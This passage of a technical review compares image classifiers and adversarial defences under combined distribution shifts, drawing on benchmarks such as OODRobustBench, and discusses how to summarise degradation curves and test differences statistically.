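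Across all the single and combined shifts in the five datasets, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 62.4%. AutoAugment raised this to 69.7%, and pretraining on ImageNet raised it to 81.5%. ADA and ME-ADA, which add adversarially altered pictures to the training data, averaged 63.0% and 62.4%. That kind of training therefore gave almost no protection against these shifts, though the experiment doesn't show whether it would have helped under attack.

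### Colour and rotation, apart and together

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) tested the same training methods on two shifts separately and then together, again without an attack. In their first task, a network sorts handwritten digits into two groups. Colour agrees with the label in 90% and 80% of pictures in the two training sets, but in only 10% of test pictures. The digits are rotated by 15° and 60° in training and by 90° in the test. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that relies only on shape can score at most 75%.

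The second task uses small NORB, the dataset of toy photographs described earlier. Lighting is correlated with the type of toy in training but not in the test, where the toys also face new directions.

| Training method | Digits: colour | Digits: rotation | Digits: both | Toys: lighting | Toys: direction | Toys: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% | 65.5% | 78.6% | 64.0% |
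| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 61.7% |
| IB-ERM | 27.8% | 62.1% | 41.2% | 66.0% | 75.9% | 61.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 85.4% | 80.5% | 69.6% |

IRM and IB-ERM are earlier methods for coping with shift, and CACM is the method Kaur and colleagues propose. On the digits, four of the 16 methods scored higher under both shifts than under colour alone, so Kaur and colleagues are not quite right that accuracy was lowest under both shifts for all algorithms. For three of the four, the difference could easily be noise. The fourth, IB-ERM, scored 13 points higher.

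Rotation could have produced this gain by disrupting the network rather than helping it. A network that relied only on colour would score 10% on the test, while guessing would score 50%. If rotation made its answers more random, its accuracy would rise towards 50%. Neither the additive nor the multiplicative prediction accounts for the fact that further disruption can raise accuracy when it is below chance.

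The results on the toys are easier to interpret. With standard training, accuracy under both shifts is only 1.5 points below accuracy under lighting alone, so the harder shift again accounts for most of the loss. CACM resists the lighting shift much better, but its accuracy under both shifts is 11 points below its lower single-shift score. If unshifted accuracy is 95%, roughly the limit set by the 5% of wrong labels in this task, adding the separate drops predicts 49% for standard training and 71% for CACM. The measured values are 64% and 70%. Under the lighting shift alone, the standard network already misclassified many of the pictures that the second shift would have made it get wrong, whereas CACM still classified them correctly. A defence that fixes a model's worst weakness may therefore reveal additive losses that the weakness had hidden.

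Kaur and colleagues explain why fixing one shift can leave another in place. They divide the causes of a picture into features that determine the label, such as a digit's shape, and attributes that affect only its appearance. In their data, shape predicts the label and colour depends on the label, so even a network that uses only shape will produce outputs that vary with colour. The right requirement is that its internal features should not vary with colour among pictures with the same label. Rotation is unrelated to the label, so the features should not vary with rotation at all.

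Many training methods impose one such requirement regardless of the data. Kaur and colleagues prove that no such requirement is valid for every relationship between label and attribute. CACM chooses a requirement for each attribute and adds a penalty to the training loss when the network violates it. On the lighting shift, the right requirement gave 85.4% accuracy and the best of three wrong ones gave 79.7%. When Kaur and colleagues swapped the roles of lighting and direction in the combined task, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.1%.

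CACM has an advantage in these comparisons because, in the digit and toy tasks, Kaur and colleagues gave it, but not the other methods, the colour or lighting of each training picture. Someone also has to specify how each attribute relates to the label. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee robustness, especially to attributes that nobody recorded.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* reports that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, while Kaur and colleagues show that it often can't. Much of this apparent disagreement probably comes from the methods. Augmentation and pretraining did best in the larger study, and neither imposes a fixed requirement on the features. IRM, which does impose one, averaged 59.8% in that study, below the ordinary ResNet-18.

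### Does the first shift do most of the damage?

In the driving study, the single-picture ViT and the convolutional network lose more at the first change than at the second, but the 16-picture policies lose more at the second. In Kaur and colleagues' digits, the pattern depends on the order of the changes. If colour changes first, accuracy under standard training falls to 30.9%, and rotation lowers it by only another 6 points. If rotation changes first, accuracy is 61.9%, and colour then lowers it by 37 points.

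A dominant factor does not by itself make the first step the largest. Suppose one of five two-level factors lowers accuracy by 40 points and the other four have no effect. The harmful factor is present in one fifth of the conditions at k = 1, two fifths at k = 2 and so on, so average accuracy falls by 8 points at every step. A steep first step followed by a plateau requires either many factors that each cause errors on mostly the same images, or accuracy reaching a floor. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the individual chains as well as the average curve.

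In all three studies, shifts usually do more harm together than alone. Where we can compute or estimate an interaction, adding the single drops mostly overstates the joint damage. This may not hold when someone chooses the changes to cause errors. When the composite attack of Hsiung and colleagues changed five factors at once, the pixel-robust CIFAR-10 network kept 21% accuracy, while adding its single losses predicted 44%. Multiplying predicts 51%, which is even further off, and using log-odds predicts 26%, the closest of the three.

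## Comparing defences that have the same clean accuracy

A buyer choosing between two defences can compare their degradation curves. The choice is easy if one curve is higher at every k. But the attacked curves of the invented classifiers A and B cross, so the choice depends on how the buyer reduces each curve to a single number.

### Summaries of a curve

A third invented classifier, C, has the same 92% clean accuracy as A and B but hardly any defence. Its robust accuracy is 10% at k = 0, then 9%, 8% and 8% as k increases.

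| Summary of robust accuracy (invented figures) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at k = 0 | 60% | 64% | 10% |
| Value at k = 3 | 39% | 14% | 8% |
| Slope, in points per factor | −7.0 | −16.9 | −0.7 |
| Share of the k = 0 value kept at k = 3 | 65% | 22% | 80% |
| Area, as the mean over k = 0 to 3 | 49% | 40% | 9% |

The value at a stated k is the easiest summary to understand, but B scores higher at k = 0 and A scores higher at every other k. A tester who picks k after seeing the curves can therefore make either defence look better.

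The slope is that of the best-fit straight line through the four points. By this measure C is the best of the three, although an attacker defeats it almost every time. The slope also can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop. For example, robust accuracies of 60, 48, 36 and 24% have a slope of −12 points per factor, and so do 60, 60, 60 and 20%.

The area gives a rainy night on a country lane the same weight as a dry day in town. If 85% of the attacked pictures had k = 0, 10% had k = 1, 4% had k = 2 and 1% had k = 3, the weighted averages would be 58% for A and 61% for B, so B would be the better choice. The weights have to describe attacked pictures, which may differ from those ordinary customers send, because an attacker who can choose when to take the photograph will wait for a rainy night.

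Accuracy in the worst condition reflects failures that are lost in an average. But it is noisy, and it falls as the tester searches more conditions. The worst condition may also differ between the defences, such as snow for one and night for the other. A customer in a country without snow would then learn little from the comparison.

### Weak models can look stable

C does well on slope because its score starts low and has little room to fall. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, address this problem by giving each model two scores. They tested trajectory predictors, which forecast the paths of road users, without attacking them. They made three tests from about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes, each holding out a different 15%: the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, those most relevant to safety, or those with unusual road layouts.

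All their measures are errors, so lower is better. For each measure they compute

ratio = error of a reference / error of the model,

once on familiar scenes and once on held-out ones. They take the geometric mean of the two ratios, then average over the measures and the three tests. For the quality score, the reference is a naive predictor that sees only the car's own past path. For the stability score, the reference is the same model trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. The table averages their scores over the three tests.

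| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive predictor ranks last for quality and first for stability, and the overall quality ranking is nearly the reverse of the stability ranking. Part of its stability comes from the road-layout test, where it scored 1.19. Its distance errors there were about a quarter lower than with the random split, on both familiar and held-out scenes. The scenes may have been easier, or the training run may have been lucky. Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shift, but they trained each model only once per test, which isn't enough to rule out luck.

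Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that a robustness measure should depend only on how a model responds to a shift. By that standard, a classifier that always answers "car" is perfectly robust, because no shift changes its output. Their measure compares a model's predicted probabilities on the original and shifted pictures, without using the correct labels. It may detect a change before accuracy falls, but it doesn't show whether the answers are right, which a buyer still needs to know.

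A tester can report each defence's quality, which is R(k) divided by the robust accuracy of a reference defence at the same k, alongside its stability, R(k)/R(0). If the reference is an ordinary adversarially trained network that scores 30% at k = 3, A has a quality of 1.3 and a stability of 65%, while C has a quality of 0.27 and a stability of 80%. The quality figures show that C is a poor defence despite its higher stability.

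### Effective robustness

Another approach is to ask whether a model does better under shift than other models with the same unshifted accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* calls the difference effective robustness. If acc₁ is accuracy without the shift and acc₂ accuracy with it, the effective robustness of model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

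where β is the trend across models trained without any special robustness method. The study fitted β to 78 such models, as a straight line on log-odds axes. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

A positive ρ is not enough to make a training method worth using, because the method may lower both accuracies. The study therefore also measures relative robustness, which is acc₂ with the method minus acc₂ without it. A video test in which a network had to label every frame in a short stretch correctly shows why both measures are necessary. Adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points on this test, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same design without adversarial training. Their accuracy fell less than expected from their clean accuracy, but their clean accuracy was so much lower that they still did worse on the test.

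The study also compared synthetic shifts, which alter existing pictures, with natural ones, which use unmodified photographs. Across 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, it found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. Among the training methods, the main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets. One network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had a ρ of 1.5 points under natural dataset shifts, although another trained on 300 million pictures had −0.2. The study dates from 2020, before networks such as CLIP, but the more recent work described earlier also suggests that variety matters more than quantity. A tester who builds the degradation curve from synthetic corruptions should therefore check at least a few conditions with unmodified photographs.

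### OODRobustBench: 706 models under attack

None of those natural-shift results includes an adversarial attack on the shifted images. Li and colleagues report such attacks in OODRobustBench, the source of the four-way comparison at the start. They took 187 of the models from published work and trained the other 519.

The 23 dataset shifts consist of 15 corruptions and eight alternative test sets, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The summary score averages the corruptions and the alternative test sets separately, then averages the two results, so each alternative test set has a weight of one eighth and each corruption one thirtieth. There are also six threat shifts, which keep the original images but use a different attack from the one used in training, such as one with a larger ε, a different norm, colour changes or small pixel displacements.

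The evaluation used the MM5 attack instead of AutoAttack because MM5 is faster. On unshifted images, robust accuracy under the two attacks differed by 0.16 points on average. Under dataset shift, MM5 was at most 0.4 points weaker than AutoAttack on the ten models tested, so the shifts do not appear to have disabled it.

| Training data and attack limit | Models | Average loss, dataset shift | Average loss, threat shift | Predicted ceiling, dataset shift | Predicted ceiling, threat shift |
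|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞, ε = 8/255 | 396 | 18 points | 18 points | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 2, ε = 0.5 | 239 | 20 points | 42 points | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, p = ∞, ε = 4/255 | 56 | 27 points | 22 points | 43% | 52% |

The remaining 15 models were trained to resist corruptions or other kinds of attack.

Strong defences lose more points than weak ones. On CIFAR-10, the defence with the highest robust accuracy falls from 70.8% to 44.5% under dataset shift, a loss of 26 points, while one of the weakest falls from 43.3% to 25.4%, a loss of 18. The weaker defence therefore looks more stable when measured by points lost, as C did, but the stronger one keeps a larger share of its robust accuracy (63% against 59%).

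Robust accuracy under shift follows robust accuracy at k = 0 closely. If R₀ is robust accuracy at k = 0 in per cent, the fitted lines for CIFAR-10 with p = ∞ are

alternative test sets: 0.64·R₀ − 6.3, with R² = 0.99,

corruptions: 0.79·R₀ − 4.2, with R² = 0.98,

where R² is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. The ceilings in the table come from extending such lines to R₀ = 100%. For CIFAR-10, the two lines then give 57.7% and 74.8%, which average 66%. This extrapolates well beyond the best model, at about 71%, so the ceiling is more a description of current methods than a limit on future ones. In the published version, Li and colleagues conclude that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift.

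The OODRobustBench website notes that the trend for robust accuracy doesn't follow from the known trend for clean accuracy, because accuracy and robustness usually trade off. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy had no evident relationship with robust accuracy under shift, partly because many of the models trained for the benchmark were accurate but not robust. Equal clean accuracy therefore gives almost no information about how defences will compare under shift and attack.

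The trend is weaker for noise, fog, contrast and artistic renditions, and weaker still when the poorer models are left out, so most of the models that depart from it are good ones. Robustness to the training attack is also a poor predictor of robustness to some unfamiliar attacks. Across the CIFAR-10 models with p = ∞, R² was 0.98 for the same attack at a larger ε but only 0.10 for pixel displacements.

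OODRobustBench applies one dataset shift at a time, so its results don't measure how robust accuracy changes with the number of shifted factors, k. One of its alternative test sets, ObjectNet, varies background, rotation and viewpoint together, but there are no separate results for each combination. We don't know whether the linear trend holds at k = 2.

### Two defences with equal clean accuracy

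OODRobustBench includes a CIFAR-10 defence that Wu and colleagues released in 2020 and another that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli released in 2022. Their clean accuracies differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. The survival rate is robust accuracy divided by unattacked accuracy.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.25% | 88.16% |
| Robust accuracy at k = 0 | 60.14% | 60.98% |
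| Survival rate at k = 0 | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Shifted accuracy, no attack | 69.82% | 69.45% |
| Robust accuracy under dataset shift | 38.20% | 35.10% |
| Survival rate under dataset shift | 54.7% | 50.5% |

Under attack, the newer defence is slightly more accurate than the older one at k = 0 but three points less accurate under shift. This reversal would hardly show in a test without attacks, where the two defences' accuracies under shift are within 0.4 points of each other. If the newer defence had the older one's survival rate under shift, its robust accuracy would be 38.0%, so nearly all of the gap comes from the attack succeeding more often against it.

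Three of the 15 corruptions appear to explain the gap. The newer defence loses 43, 46 and 38 points of robust accuracy under impulse, Gaussian and shot noise, while the average defence loses 12, 9 and 8. The newer defence's extra losses total 31 + 37 + 30 = 98 points. Divided by 15, they lower its corruption average by 6.5 points, and half of that, 3.3 points, carries over to its overall figure. Without these extra losses, it would score about 38.4%, level with the older defence.

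Effective robustness leads to the same conclusion. For CIFAR-10, the average of the two fitted lines predicts about 37.8% for the older defence and 38.4% for the newer one. The older defence is close to this trend, and the newer one is about three points below it.

Li and colleagues found no such collapse in three other released models trained the same way, including one that also used extra synthetic data, so the collapse is not a property of the training method. They found similar collapses in every model trained with AutoAugment or another augmentation scheme, IDBH, but don't know the cause. A buyer should therefore test the exact network they will deploy, since a good result for another network trained by the same method may not carry over.

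Two ImageNet defences in the same benchmark show a different pattern.

| | ViT-B | ViT-S-ConvStem |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 72.98% | 72.58% |
| Robust accuracy at k = 0 | 48.34% | 48.46% |
| Shifted accuracy, no attack | 42.38% | 39.24% |
| Robust accuracy under dataset shift | 20.43% | 17.83% |

Here ViT-S-ConvStem and ViT-B differ even without an attack. If ViT-S-ConvStem had ViT-B's survival rate under shift, 48%, it would score 18.9%. So about 1.5 of the 2.6 points between them come from the shift alone, and 1.1 from the attack.

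### Is it worth testing under shift?

To see how far the linear trend could replace testing under shift, suppose robust accuracy at k = 0 varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. With the slope and R² for corruptions, the typical prediction error is

7.9 × √(0.02/0.98) ≈ 1.1 points.

Two defences with equal robust accuracy at k = 0 would typically differ by about 1.6 points under corruption, which is too small to matter for most pairs.

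But the trend is weakest among the best models, the ones a buyer chooses between. In the 2023 version of the ranking, which also counts unfamiliar attacks, the defence with the noise problem fell from 22nd to 57th. An average also makes such problems look small. A 46-point loss under Gaussian noise is a serious fault in a night-time camera, even if it moves the overall figure by only about a point.

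The sensible compromise is to use robust accuracy at k = 0 to discard weak defences, then test the remaining few under shift. If two defences have the same robust accuracy at k = 0, the trend predicts the same result for both under shift, so the difference between their curves equals the difference in their effective robustness. This is useful for k = 2 and above, where nobody has fitted a trend and a tester with three defences can't fit one.

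### How large a difference counts

Both defences should face the same source pictures in the same conditions, with a separate attack computed against each. Let b be the number of pictures that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. Pictures on which they agree have no effect on the difference in accuracy, which is (b − c)/n for n pictures. Its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

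If defences A and B are tested on the same n = 1,000 pictures, and b = 60 are classified correctly only by A and c = 40 only by B, then A leads by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.0 point. If each defence were tested on a different set of 1,000 pictures, with accuracies near 50%, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

The next table gives the smallest true difference that a test on 1,000 pictures would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. The last column corrects for testing all 96 conditions.

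| Pictures that only one defence gets right | Standard error | Detectable in one test | Detectable with 96 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10% | 1.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| 20% | 1.4 points | 4.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 40% | 2.0 points | 5.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Different pictures, accuracies near 50% | 2.2 points | 6.3 points | 9.6 points |

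To detect a difference of one point when the defences disagree on 10% of pictures, a tester needs about 7,800 pictures.

Without a correction, 96 tests of two identical defences at the 5% level would produce about five "significant" differences by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method can detect more real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/96, the next with 0.05/95 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Naming one main comparison before testing, such as robust accuracy at k = 2, is better still. Results for single conditions are then treated as tentative until checked on new pictures.

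A claim about a whole shell needs a different calculation, because pictures in the same condition tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a tester has tried 8 of the 24 conditions at k = 2, with 1,000 pictures each, and A's leads are 6, 4, 7, −2, 5, 3, 8 and 1 points. The average lead is 4.0. Treating the 8,000 results as independent, with 10% disagreement, gives a 95% interval of 3.3 to 4.7. But the leads vary between conditions with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the standard error of the average is 3.3/√8 ≈ 1.2. With eight conditions, that gives a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 6.8. A claim that covers untested conditions should use this wider interval. If the same source pictures appear in every condition, a bootstrap (repeated random resampling of the data) should keep all versions of a picture together.

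Neither interval covers variation between training runs. The intervals are enough for choosing between two finished networks, but showing that one training method beats another requires several networks trained with each.

Equal clean accuracy needs evidence too, because a test on too few pictures can miss a real difference. If the defences of Wu and colleagues and of Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli disagree on 5% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures when unattacked, the 95% interval for their difference in accuracy is roughly −0.35 to 0.53 points, so we could call them equal to within about half a point. If they disagree on 20% of the attacked pictures, their 0.84-point difference under attack at k = 0 is only 1.9 standard errors and could be chance.

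### Which training choices help

Li and colleagues also compared training choices. The table gives robust accuracy before and after each change, and effective robustness relative to the trend under dataset shift. All rows except the last are for CIFAR-10.

| Change | Robust accuracy at k = 0 | Under dataset shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add synthetic training pictures | 57.2 → 66.2% | 35.9 → 42.8% | 0.3 → 0.7 |
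| Use a much larger network | 60.9 → 64.8% | 38.5 → 41.4% | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Replace random cropping with TrivialAugment | 52.4 → 54.2% | 31.6 → 32.9% | −0.6 → −0.5 |
| Replace random cropping with AutoAugment | 52.4 → 55.1% | 31.6 → 32.2% | −0.6 → −1.9 |
| Add variation regularisation | 52.4 → 49.9% | 31.6 → 31.8% | −0.6 → 1.5 |
| Replace ResNet-152 with ViT-B (ImageNet) | 43.6 → 45.9% | 14.1 → 18.0% | −1.3 → 1.5 |

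Extra data and larger networks improve robust accuracy under shift mainly by improving it at k = 0. AutoAugment is about a point ahead of the other augmentation scheme at k = 0 but nearly a point behind it under shift. Variation regularisation, a method designed for unfamiliar attacks, has better effective robustness than the standard method, but its clean accuracy is 72.7%, compared with 86.5% for the standard method. Some of these comparisons use models from different papers, so other settings may differ as well.

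A change to a defence can also improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks much more than robustness to dataset shifts. Hypersphere embedding, which changes how the network compares its features with each class, raised average robust accuracy from 27.9% to 46.2% under the threat shifts, but only from 32.1% to 32.5% under dataset shift.

Adversarial training may also make a network rely more on misleading features, such as a background that usually accompanies the label. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, published in 2026, analyses when this happens. In its model, a core feature always agrees with the label, and a misleading feature agrees with it in a share ζ of the training examples. The paper compares a simple classifier with a second one trained on the same data after it has been perturbed to fool the first. Both are tested on data where the misleading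 feature is uninformative.

With p = 2, the perturbations gave no consistent improvement. With p = ∞, they often reduced reliance on the misleading feature when ζ was moderate. When ζ was high, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn than the misleading one, and did harm if it was harder.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the core feature has average strength μ₁ in the direction of the label, and the misleading feature has average strength μ₂ in the direction it indicates. Because the misleading feature is sometimes wrong, its average strength in the direction of the label is (2ζ − 1)·μ₂. A p = ∞ perturbation subtracts ε from both averages, so the weaker signal loses a larger share of its strength. With μ₁ = μ₂ = 1, ζ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, the core signal falls by 10% and the misleading one by 20%. With μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.95, the misleading signal falls by less than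 6%, which makes it more useful to the classifier relative to the core signal.

The experiments used only artificial data with two features, but ordinary adversarial training gave the same pattern as the two-stage version. The separability of each feature is hard to measure in real photographs, so testers have to check a defence directly by attacking pictures in which the usual link between label and background is broken.

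Pretraining helped most in the 2025 and 2026 studies of combined shifts described earlier, but neither study shows whether the benefit survives an attack.

The highest robust accuracies in OODRobustBench are 70.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and 59.8% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Under dataset shift, the same two models score 44.5% and 23.6%. These models date from 2023, so later defences may well have exceeded these figures. A buyer can look for newer defences in RobustBench's public ranking, but would still have to measure them under shift.
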